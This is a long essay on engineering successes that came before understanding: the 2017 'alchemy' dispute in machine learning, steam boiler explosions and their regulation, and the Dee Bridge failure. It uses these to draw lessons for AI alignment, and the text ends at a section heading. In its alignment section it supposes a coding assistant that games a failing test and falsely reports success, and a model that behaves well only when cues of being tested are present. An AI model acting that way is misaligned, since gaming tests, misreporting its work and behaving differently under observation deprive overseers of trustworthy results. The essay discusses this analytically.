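# Engineering successes that came before understanding, the failures that followed, and what they suggest for AI alignment

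## Working before being understood: the dispute and its terms

Engineers have often made things that worked before anyone could say why. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, and shipwrights shaped good hulls for thousands of years without equations for the motion of water. Sometimes the lack of an explanation did little harm, but in other cases engineers made a proven design larger or lighter, or used it somewhere new, and it failed in a way nobody had foreseen. Machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, has a similar gap between practice and explanation. This is a safety concern for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because developers rely on methods that seem to work but that they can only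 partly explain.

### The alchemy dispute of 2017

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and his co-author Ben Recht won the "test of time" award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported that he granted that alchemists had discovered metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, much as machine learning had produced programs that beat people at Go and recognise voices. But alchemists also thought they could turn base metal into gold, and it took the Scientific Revolution to dismantle their theories. Rahimi worried about the new methods being used in systems that run healthcare and shape public debate, which he said ought to rest on verifiable and rigorous knowledge.

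His evidence came from everyday practice, and he and Recht described some of it in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which changes the network's many numerical settings in small steps, each meant to reduce its error. They also adjust the network's design until gradient descent can train it. Because they chose the design to suit gradient descent, switching to a faster procedure may produce a network that fits its training data better but does worse on new data. In another example, changing the order in which the computer added up numbers led to a very different training result. The two conceded that a further example from the talk, in which a change in rounding had made training fail, was only a software bug.

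Their request was modest. By rigour they meant better experiments more than new mathematics, and they did not want the field to slow down. They objected to people giving "because it worked" as the first justification, when it should be the last.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research and one of the people who had kept neural networks alive when they were out of fashion, answered the next day. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the alchemy charge insulting and, more to the point, wrong. The telescope came before the theory of optics, he wrote, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He had an explanation for the order: theorists naturally study simple phenomena, and nobody tempts them into a complicated one until it has practical importance. Complaining about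 the lag was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". (Watt improved the steam engine; the other two helped to found thermodynamics.)

LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude had done damage before. He argued that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because no one could prove that training them would converge on a good answer, although in practice it often did. They turned to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post of early 2018, agreed with him about anyone who has a practical goal. For anyone who wants to learn the terrain, it defended starting under the street light and then moving the light outwards.

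The disagreement narrowed quickly. Within hours Rahimi wrote that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun agreed that these were good but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would always exist. He pointed out that physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either. In a February 2019 abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* workshop, he called trial and error "perfectly legitimate" but inefficient, and said the task was to find "the equivalent of thermodynamics" for learning.

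So the two agreed that explanation was worth having and disagreed mostly about manners and priorities. LeCun's list of inventions is good evidence about how knowledge grows but much weaker evidence about safety. A telescope whose optics nobody can explain hurts no one, whereas steam boilers kept exploding while scientists were still developing the theory.

After ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that LeCun had the history wrong. Gilbert said earlier engineering was based on natural science, so an engineer who knows the basic dynamics can dam a river of any size. Large language models, he argued, have outgrown anyone's ability to investigate them scientifically. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts a 2026 analysis of rigour in AI from a similar view of the traditional sciences, in which reliable technology typically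 grows out of theory.

The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf took the other side in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*. He argued that knowledge can flow "uphill" from tinkering to fundamental law. Thermodynamics emerged from a long and confusing period of improving steam engines, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came in the 19th century, after millennia of shipbuilding. He also warned that alchemy promised far more than it delivered, and that people now put similar trust in algorithms.

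Dijkgraaf has the stronger case on steam, since the engine plainly came before the theory. Gilbert's remark about size is the more interesting half of his objection. He is in effect claiming that a good theory lets an engineer change the scale of a thing without surprises, but bridge engineers with respectable theories of mechanics have sometimes been surprised.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes a more radical version of LeCun's position. It argues that for complex systems such as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, practice must come before theory and may stay ahead of it permanently. By contrast, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is already taking shape, but they admit that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than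 science". Rahimi used the word "alchemy" in his speech more than eight years earlier.

### What "understood" can mean

People in this dispute have used "understanding" to mean several things. In a *Science* news report, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) separated Rahimi's complaint, that researchers cannot say why their methods work, from the "black box" problem of explaining how a particular system reached a particular conclusion. For questions of safety, it helps to distinguish having a theory, knowing the mechanism, and knowing the limits.

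A theory is a set of general principles from which one can work out how a thing will behave, as thermodynamics is. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, has only fragments of one. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* thinks that in 2016 the field could offer little beyond the observation that its methods worked well, and that by 2026 it had added "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training, and some results about idealised networks of infinite width or depth. Another commenter, on *Quick paper review*, finds the theory impressive but notes that it has been very hard to connect to the most advanced models. Even a complete theory can yield few answers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, but turbulent flow remains extremely hard to calculate.

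Knowing the mechanism means being able to trace how the parts produce the result. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every internal value and every training step of a neural network. The network's complexity still makes its mechanism hard to trace. No one can tell from a complete list of several hundred billion numbers why a model refused one request and granted another, so a useful description of the mechanism has to be at a level where that question has an answer.

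To know the limits is to know where the thing stops working. Flow in a pipe shows how far this can come apart from solving the equations. Engineers calculate a single figure, the Reynolds number:

Re = (density × speed × pipe diameter) / viscosity

Fluid flows smoothly at low Reynolds numbers and becomes turbulent at high ones. An engineer who cannot calculate the path of a single eddy can still predict when the formulas for smooth flow will stop applying and how a wider pipe will affect the flow.

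Machine learning has at least one result of this sort. The learning rate is the size of the steps a network takes in training. In a network set up the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value that engineers tune on a small, cheap model is wrong for a large one. A method called maximal update parameterization rescales the quantities involved so that the best value stays nearly constant, which lets developers tune the small model and use the same setting on the large one. Simon and colleagues note that both models must be wide enough and that the theory does not yet fully explain how well the method works at practical sizes. The result is small and concerns the efficiency of training, but it shows that people can learn how a method behaves at a larger scale well before they have a theory of the whole system.

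Knowing the limits matters most for safety because someone has to decide whether to rely on a system under particular conditions. Engineers who have no theory are often quite safe if they stay within the tested range (the sizes, loads and conditions in which a design has been shown to work), while those with an excellent theory can still be in danger if they apply it past its limits of validity, where it no longer holds. Simon and colleagues write that in mature sciences, the boundaries are taught "together with the science so that it may be used reliably".

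Testing alone shows a range of conditions in which a design works, but seldom where it stops working. An engineer who has built ten successful bridges of up to 100 metres knows very little about how the design will perform at 150 metres, and using it there is extrapolation. The limit may also depend on a variable that nobody thought to record, in which case each further success makes people more confident without teaching them anything about that limit. Theory and mechanism matter to safety chiefly because people can use them to work out which variables to watch. A workable standard of understanding is therefore to know enough about the factors that make a thing work to predict where it will stop working. This requires much more than a record of success, though much less than a complete theory.

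### Alignment, and how it could work without being understood

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. If a company asks an AI programming assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test, or alter it so that it always passes, and report success. Alignment is separate from capability, since both assistants may be equally skilled, and a more capable system can do more damage if its alignment fails.

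Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of behaving. They then train it further towards the behaviour they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which LeCun describes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to make the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. Usually a second network learns to predict the ratings, since people cannot score millions of answers by hand. In one variant, another AI model does the rating. Developers may also write down principles, such as being honest and not helping with weapons, and have a model judge or revise answers against them.

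All these methods reward the model's outputs on the prompts used in training, and the training process itself determines what changes inside the model. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this point in a 2023 talk quoted by VentureBeat: "what we build is a process which builds the thing".

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. In its most detailed form, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for "features" (patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice) and "circuits" (the steps by which layers of the network combine features into a result). Simon and colleagues credit this work with many striking discoveries in large models, but describe it as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement more than on general laws. Interpretability might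 reveal the limits of alignment, but it rests on assumptions, for example that only a small share of the features is active on any one input, and researchers do not yet know when those assumptions fail.

Alignment that works without being understood would look much like success from the outside. A model would follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and pass every test its developers set, perhaps across many millions of conversations. The developers would still not know which features of the training produced the good conduct, or whether it would persist in a more capable model, a task lasting weeks instead of minutes, or a setting unlike anything in the tests.

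Two models could have identical test records even if training gave one a general tendency to act as users intend and gave the other good conduct that depends on some cue that happens to be present whenever people test it. The difference would appear only when the cue was missing. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes a milder, related problem. He says there is always a long tail of questions outside the training set, and a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail on one of them. His examples concern knowledge, and whether conduct breaks down in the same way is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

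Some critics have already applied Rahimi's word, "alchemy", to AI alignment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled Chapter 11, on how AI companies approach alignment, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's online resources. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, where they think a failed extrapolation could kill everyone.

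### Questions to put to each case

It is easy to draw an analogy between boilers and language models, and to misuse it by picking only the convenient details. Asking the same questions about each engineering case, whether it ended well or badly, gives some protection against this.

- What worked, and over what tested range? A design that had stood for fifty years at one size has a different claim to trust from one that had stood for five.
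- What did nobody know? The gap might have been the theory, the mechanism or the limits, and the people involved may or may not have been aware of it.
- What changed? Engineers may have altered the size, weight, material, speed or surroundings, sometimes in steps so small that no single one looked like extrapolation.
- What warnings came? A warning sign is odd behaviour, short of failure, that someone saw beforehand. It matters who saw it and how they explained it.
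- What happened? The answer should name the failure mode, the particular way in which the thing failed, such as buckling or fatigue, and say whether the designers had considered it.
- What restored safety? It may have been a theory. It may equally have been a heavier structure, a rule of thumb, a programme of tests, an inspector or a law, and in some cases the remedy came long before the explanation.

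## Steam boilers, 1800–1915

LeCun's point about practice running ahead of theory fits the steam engine better than the boiler that supplied it. The boiler, a closed metal vessel over a fire, makes steam and has to contain it, and the engine turns that steam into motion. Inventors improved engines for more than a century without a theory of heat, and the engines themselves were not especially dangerous. Hundreds of boilers exploded, and explosions continued fifty years after physicists had developed one.

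### Watt's low pressure and what replaced it

James Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, gives a range of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) in an essay reprinted in IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton designed their typical engine for steam below atmospheric pressure, which is about 14.7 psi. Watt could use such steam because he condensed it in a separate cold vessel, which left a near-vacuum on one side of the piston. Even low-pressure steam on the other side could then push the piston with considerable force.

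Early boilers were sometimes more likely to cave in than to burst. Edward Marten, chief engineer of a boiler-inspection company in the English Midlands, collected accident reports from across the century. His *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) describes early boilers in which the pressure dropped so low that the air outside crushed them. Makers learned to fit a valve that let air in. Some designers proposed boilers with wooden shells, hooped like barrels.

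Watt knew that higher-pressure steam would give more power for less fuel, but he opposed it because he thought the boilers would explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines with no condenser, in which steam well above atmospheric pressure pushed the piston and then escaped into the air. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating his accidents in the newspapers. He may have been right, since their firm sold competing engines, but accidents did multiply, as Watt had expected.

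In an 1805 text reproduced by The Hopkin Thomas Project, Evans argued that a boiler merely needed to be "strong in proportion to the power" its owner wanted from it. The principle is correct, and engineers could already do the calculation for a new, sound boiler, but they could not tell how strong a particular boiler still was after two years of work on a muddy river.

High-pressure steam took hold on the western rivers. The *New Orleans*, a scaled-up version of Robert Fulton's Hudson River boats, began regular service on the lower Mississippi in 1812, coped badly with the shallow, turbulent water, and was lost when it ran aground in 1814. Boats there needed light, cheap, powerful engines. Bernhardt (2008), in a history thesis titled *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, follows the historian Louis Hunter in describing the change as a series of steps. Engineers first raised the pressure in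 their condensing engines, then began disconnecting the condenser to fight strong currents, and finally left it off. Eastern boats on calmer rivers ran at 4 to 8 psi. Western boats started at 50 to 125 psi, and by the mid-1850s some ran above 200.

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. By the US Commissioner of Patents' count, 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 by 1848. Later historians' estimates of the deaths range from 2,221 to 3,270, but historians agree that most of the explosions happened on the western rivers.

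Thermodynamics developed over the same years. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his argument that the work an engine can get from heat depends on the temperatures between which it operates. That May the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour, killing 13. Rudolf Clausius gave the theory a sound basis in 1850, as did William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851. In December 1850 two boilers of the *Knoxville* exploded at a New Orleans wharf, and one landed in the ladies' cabin of another boat. Engineers could not use the new theory to predict when a riveted iron plate would tear. It did explain why high pressure saved coal, since steam at higher pressure is hotter, and if anything this gave owners another reason to raise the pressure.

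### What the plate had to bear

The sum that matters for bursting comes from mechanics and takes a few lines. Imagine slicing a cylindrical boiler in half along its length. The steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to its pressure (counting only the excess over the air outside) multiplied by the area of the slice, which is the diameter times the length. The metal along the two cut edges has to hold the halves together, and its area is twice the thickness of the plate times the length. Divide one by the other, and the length cancels:

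hoop stress = (pressure × radius) / thickness

Engineers call the stress around the boiler's circumference hoop stress because the plate does the same job as the hoops on a barrel. The stress along the boiler, calculated in a similar way from the force on the two ends, is half as large.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives the dimensions of the boilers on the standard western steamboat after 1840. The boat carried up to seven, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick. With a radius of 21 inches, the stress in the plate is 10 × 21 / 0.25, or 840 psi, at a steam pressure of 10 psi. It rises to 8,400 psi at 100 psi and 16,800 psi at 200 psi. An engineer who moved from Watt's range of pressures to Evans's in the same sort of boiler therefore multiplied the stress by ten or twenty.

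Even so, sound wrought-iron plate should have held. It tears at about 50,000 psi, which gives a factor of safety of about six at a steam pressure of 100 psi and three at 200. The factor of safety is the load a structure could carry divided by the load its users expect it to carry. Real boilers had a much smaller margin, for several reasons.

Makers riveted the cylinder together from small sheets. The rivet holes remove metal, so a seam with a single row of rivets keeps little more than half the strength of the plate, about 28,000 psi. The factor of safety falls to 3.3 at 100 psi and 1.7 at 200. Lengthwise seams carry the full hoop stress, and seams around the boiler carry half as much. This is why, in Marten's experience, plain cylindrical boilers generally opened first along a lengthwise seam over the fire. Many makers had put those seams in one continuous line from end to end, so a tear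 could keep spreading along the line.

Corrosion then thins the plate. Marten describes a boiler at Sheffield that blew out in 1865 where a leaking seam had reduced the iron to an eighth of an inch in about eighteen months. Halving the thickness of a quarter-inch plate doubles the stress, so in the river boiler at 200 psi the stress would reach 33,600 psi at a seam that can withstand 28,000. The boiler would burst at its normal working pressure. There were often warning signs. People at Aberaman in Wales had watched the inside of the boilers corrode for years and did not think it dangerous, and in 1864 two of the boilers exploded together.

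Overheating can use up a boiler's safety margin in minutes. Water keeps the metal above a fire fairly cool, and iron that loses contact with the water becomes red-hot and soft. This can happen when the water level falls, or when mineral scale (Marten calls it scurf) builds up on the inside and insulates the plate. In one boiler that had gone six weeks without cleaning, the iron over the fire had sagged and thinned from half an inch to a sixteenth. Western steamboats were vulnerable to overheating because they carried only about an inch of water above the flues, the tubes that took hot gas from the fire through the boiler. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. Langlois and colleagues note that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near landings.

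When a boiler's shell tears, the hot water inside turns the tear into an explosion. Pressure keeps the water liquid far above its ordinary boiling point, so when the shell opens and the pressure drops, much of the water flashes into steam and widens the tear. Bernhardt gives the kind of comparison made at the time, that a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 psi held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

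The hoop-stress formula also doesn't apply to the flues, because steam presses on them from the outside and they fail by crushing inward. In the 1850s William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer and boiler-maker (biography reproduced by Electric Scotland), put iron tubes in a water bath and raised the pressure until they collapsed. The longer the tube, the weaker it was, and in most boilers the flues had about a third of the strength of the shell. Most people had assumed that the flues were the strongest part of the boiler because they were narrow. Fairbairn's remedy was to fix stiff iron rings around the tube. Two rings on a 24-foot flue made it behave like three 8-foot flues.

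Low pressure did not guarantee safety either, because stress also increases with a boiler's radius and with a poor shape. Marten thought that perhaps no boiler had exploded more often than the round "haystack" type of the Midlands. Some were 20 feet across, and their flat or dished bottoms flexed each time the pressure changed. In the United States, according to a congressional report of 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers, which were mostly in the East, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. Leveson writes that Watt's predictions were correct, and they were correct about the western rivers, but his rule of keeping the pressure down addressed only one of the factors that determine the stress in a boiler.

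### Why valves and plugs disappointed

Public alarm pushed makers to add two safety devices. A safety valve is a plug in the top of the boiler, held down by a weight, that lifts and lets steam out when the steam pushes harder than the weight. A fusible plug is a piece of soft alloy set into the boiler wall or flue. It should melt if the boiler gets too hot, either sounding an alarm or opening a small hole.

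Marten's figures give some idea of how much such devices could achieve. He collected 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and warned that many of the causes in his records were probably wrong. He could not assign a cause to 397. Of the other 649, he attributed 145 to worn-out or corroded boilers, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, and 119 to collapsing flues. In these three groups, about three in five of the 649, the boiler was too weak. He attributed another 137 to excess pressure and 114 to low water or scale. A safety valve set for a new boiler does not protect an old one that bursts below that setting, so even perfect valves would have prevented only a minority of these explosions.

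Safety valves were far from perfect, because people tied them down. Marten's excess-pressure group consists largely of cases in which someone had wedged or overloaded the valve. Some captains did it to win races. Bernhardt quotes an 1830 report of one who jumped on the valve and swore that he would beat the other boat or blow up. Another reason was safety. A steamboat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat, and its passengers might drown. Engineers therefore wanted to be able to raise the pressure for a few minutes, and they habitually disabled anything that stopped them. Leveson argues that designers assumed operators would be rational, careful and capable, when the real ones had little training and good economic reasons to override the devices. After explosions, owners and operators got most of the blame, and designers very little.

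Fusible plugs had a subtler fault, and it took an experiment to find it.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that aimed to bring science to craftsmen, appointed a committee on boiler explosions. The committee had no money and planned to send out questionnaires. That year a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis, killing some sixty people, and Congress told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on the problem. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache asked for about $1,500. Historians usually call Ingham's funding the first federal research grant.

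The committee built two small boilers to test engineers' theories of the time. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across with brass ends, so that the experimenters could watch the water. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers in the steam and the water, and a gauge that the experimenters could check against the true water level.

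The committee found that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which one popular theory blamed for explosions. It also found that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. Another popular theory had held that cold water flashed into a burst of high-pressure steam when it met very hot steam or metal. Finally, the committee took boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually until they blew up. The slow rise was as destructive as a fast one, although Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

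French law then required fusible alloys in steamboat boilers. The committee found that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy, so that the remaining metal no longer melted at the right temperature. A plug could gradually become ineffective over months without looking any different. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which would protect it from the pressure while still letting heat reach it.

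A second group under Walter Johnson, a Philadelphia chemist, built a machine to pull samples of boiler metal apart at different temperatures, which nobody in the United States had done before. The programme took almost seven years. The Franklin Institute printed its first report for the Treasury in 1836, and Johnson's results on materials followed in 1837. The Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

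These experiments were good, but they changed very little for years. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. People still believed the disproved theories decades later. In 1866 an English jury blamed decomposed steam for an explosion at Leicester, though Marten thought the maker had weakened the boiler's shell by cutting a manhole in it.

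The one device that came directly out of the research was a "safety guard" developed by Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son. It used Bache's principle, with the alloy inside a tube, and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats. Bernhardt, who wrote a thesis on the device, says it apparently did not work well. Chemists struggled to produce an alloy that melted at the right temperature. The boats' engineers called the guards "humbug", resented losing control over their machinery, and had got rid of them by the early 1860s.

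### Inspectors, insurers and a code

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress had resisted legislation for years but passed a law within months. The act required local federal judges to appoint inspectors, who would examine each boiler twice a year for a $5 fee from the owner. It set no criteria for the inspections. Langlois and colleagues consider the typical inspection perfunctory or fraudulent, and useless either way without a pressure test. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but hardly anyone sued, partly because the owners often had no money to pay.

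The act of 1852 set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service whose inspectors did not depend on fees from owners. Once a year they had to test every boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and they could order repairs at any time. The act required an adequate water supply to the boiler, plate stamped to show its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case. It also limited working pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 according to Bernhardt, but boats commonly ignored the limit. By Bernhardt's account, boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170.

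The water test requires little theory. Cold water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler splits and leaks during the test instead of exploding. The inspector does not have to know why a boiler has weakened, or what its plate was like when new, to find out whether it can withstand one and a half times its working pressure with whatever rust and bad riveting it has. Annual retesting, the feed-water rule and the licences were also important because a single test could not show how the boiler would behave with low water and a hot fire, or what another year of corrosion would do.

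Congress did not extend the law to boilers on land, where explosions continued. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Only 15 were on boats and other floating equipment, while the largest group, 47, was in sawmills and woodworking shops. Many more boilers were on land than afloat by then, so the lower count afloat only suggests that the law helped.

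In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, testing and double safety valves in 1817, but Parliament did nothing. In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester mill-owners formed an association that inspected its members' boilers regularly and promised to pay up to £300 for damage if a boiler it had approved exploded. Fairbairn reported in 1863 that there had been three accidents and two deaths in eight years among an average of 1,600 boilers. Owners who volunteered for inspection were probably more careful than the rest, so inspection was probably not the only reason for the low numbers. The association's engineer, Lavington Fletcher, summed up its view by quoting another engineer: "boilers burst because they are not strong enough". He found it very hard to convince anyone of this after an accident, because owners and makers preferred to accuse the attendant of letting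 the water run low.

Fairbairn's association existed partly to prevent government intervention. By the 1870s, about fifty boiler explosions a year were still killing sixty or seventy people across the country, and the association was asking the government for an official inquiry into every explosion. Parliament provided for such inquiries in 1882. In 1905, according to figures Leveson cites, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population.

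Of those American deaths, 58 came from one explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes it as one of the most important failures that proved the need for boiler laws. The society began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a 114-page book of rules for making and inspecting boilers. Forty-nine states and all the Canadian provinces have since written parts of it into law. Insurers had also been encouraging safer boilers by covering only equipment built and run with proper care.

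### Theory, research or regulation

The dates suggest that boiler safety did not depend mainly on thermodynamics. In 1905 Britain and the United States had the same thermodynamics, by then half a century old, but the American death toll was 27 times higher. Steamboats had become much safer before the theory existed.

That second claim comes from Langlois and colleagues, who divided the number of explosions by the distance that passengers and crew had travelled, which earlier historians had thought impossible. On their figures, explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850, but travel grew more than thirty-fold. Their yearly rates average about 0.059 explosions per million person-miles for 1825–1827 and about 0.008 for 1848–1852, a fall of some 85 per cent before the effective law began to make a difference. For 1853–1860 the average is about 0.002. The rates for some single years are unreliable.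 The highest, for 1830, is probably overstated, because the table gives that year the same mileage as 1828 although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter. The overall trend does not depend on that year.

They then tried to separate the effect of the laws from the trend with a regression that accounted for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 act had no detectable effect, but the 1852 act had a large one. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 1853 would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022.

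The size of the law's effect is uncertain because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before 1852 many boats adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that fed the boiler even when the boat was standing still, which removed the main cause of low water at landings. Wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron for the ends of boilers, and clear glass water gauges became practical. In 1849 the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. The economists tested whether the break in the data fitted a different year better, and found no significant break in 1848 or 1850 and the best fit in 1852. I would not expect a pump that spread over several years to produce such a sharp drop, but with only eight years of data after the law, nobody can rule it out.

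Langlois and colleagues' own evidence gives little support to their conclusion that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their regression includes no measure of research, and the improvement was well under way before the Institute began testing boilers. The early gains fit better with what Hunter called "plodding progress", in which mechanics machined parts more accurately and made boilers that a crew could clean in three hours instead of six. Research probably helped less directly, by showing legislators what to require and by discrediting theories that made explosions seem beyond anyone's control.

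Most of what made boilers safer was not thermodynamics but practical knowledge of how strong the iron was, where it failed, how fast it thinned and how to keep it covered with water. Somebody also had to make owners act on that knowledge. Fairbairn's work on flues is the clearest case of a research result leading directly to a safer design, and it studied tubes under pressure without drawing on the theory of heat.

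### Leveson's lesson for software

Leveson wrote her essay in 1992 to warn programmers, who were then beginning to put computers in charge of dangerous machinery. Some of her dates are wrong. She gives 1786 as the year Watt repaired the model engine that set him thinking, but he repaired it in the winter of 1763–64 and patented the separate condenser in 1769. She puts Thomas Newcomen's engine at around 1700, but the first one known to have worked dates from 1712. She also calls Edison an eighteenth-century inventor. These errors don't damage her argument, and her dates for the end of Watt's patent and for the steamboat act are right. A more serious weakness is that she relies on the rising number of explosions and doesn't mention the falling rate, which makes it seem that steamboat owners learned nothing until Congress forced them to.

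Nancy Leveson's main parallel is that boilers lagged behind engines as software lagged behind computer hardware. She compares two emergency shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of very simple code, which its engineers could check by formal methods as well as by testing. The British one, for the Sizewell B reactor, had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control, breaking an old rule that the two should be independent. She also cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers left out the usual hardware safety locks because they trusted the software. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company then added hardware safety devices.

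Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high voltage dangerous and designed safety devices for it, to that of Watt, who had tried to hold back high-pressure steam. But she insisted that engineers should test the assumptions behind such devices, and her comparison with the boiler-makers is strongest on this point. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on each answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where copies of a part wear out at random and rarely fail together. Most computerised airliners relied on it when she wrote. N-version programming works only if different programmers make different mistakes, and several experiments had already cast doubt on that.

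## The Dee Bridge, 1847

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester also depended on a safeguard that nobody had properly tested. It carried trains on long cast-iron girders, and iron bars along each girder were meant to hold it together if the casting cracked. On 24 May 1847, eight months after the bridge was finished, one of the girders broke under a passenger train and five people died. Stephenson was one of Britain's most eminent engineers, and railways had been using girders of this type for more than fifteen years.

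### The girder and its ties

Bending squeezes the metal along the top of a loaded beam and stretches the metal along the bottom. The level in between where it does neither is called the neutral axis. Cast iron resists squeezing much better than stretching, so engineers gave cast-iron girders a much larger flange (the horizontal plate along the edge) at the bottom than at the top. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the ratio of bottom flange to top flange at the Dee was 16 to 3, matching the ratio of the metal's strength in compression to its strength in tension.

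Foundries seldom cast beams longer than about 35 feet, and each span of the Dee bridge was almost 100 feet long. According to Henry Petroski's *Why Things Break* (2007), the designers bolted three castings end to end and clamped them together with wrought-iron bars, called ties. Wrought iron cost more than cast iron but withstood stretching far better. The ties ran low along the middle casting, then sloped up to brackets on top of the girder at each end. They were meant to keep cracks from opening and to stop the span from falling if a casting broke. In a 2004 column for *American Scientist*, Petroski called the ties a "belts-and-suspenders safety measure".

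The trouble lay in the brackets. They put the ends of the ties well above the neutral axis, which Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* calls a fatal mistake. A tie that pulls with tension T at a height e above the neutral axis squeezes the girder lengthwise with a force T, and also bends it with a turning effect, or moment:

moment = T × e

This moment bends the girder the same way a train does, adding compression to the small top flange and tension to the bottom one. By the same calculation, a tie below the neutral axis bends the girder upwards and counteracts the load. The ties may therefore have helped in the middle of the span, where they ran low, while doing harm towards the ends.

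Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who examined the bridge for the government, had a different complaint, that the ties were loose. He and the civil engineer James Walker concluded that the ties slackened as the girder bent and so carried little or no load. Whether the ties pulled in the wrong place or hardly pulled at all, they did not provide the reserve of strength Stephenson was counting on.

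*Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), a student case study at Pennsylvania State University, gives the castings alone a factor of safety of about 1.5. Stephenson relied on the ties to raise it to an acceptable level, but he had no way of calculating how much they added.

### Fifteen years of bridges that stood

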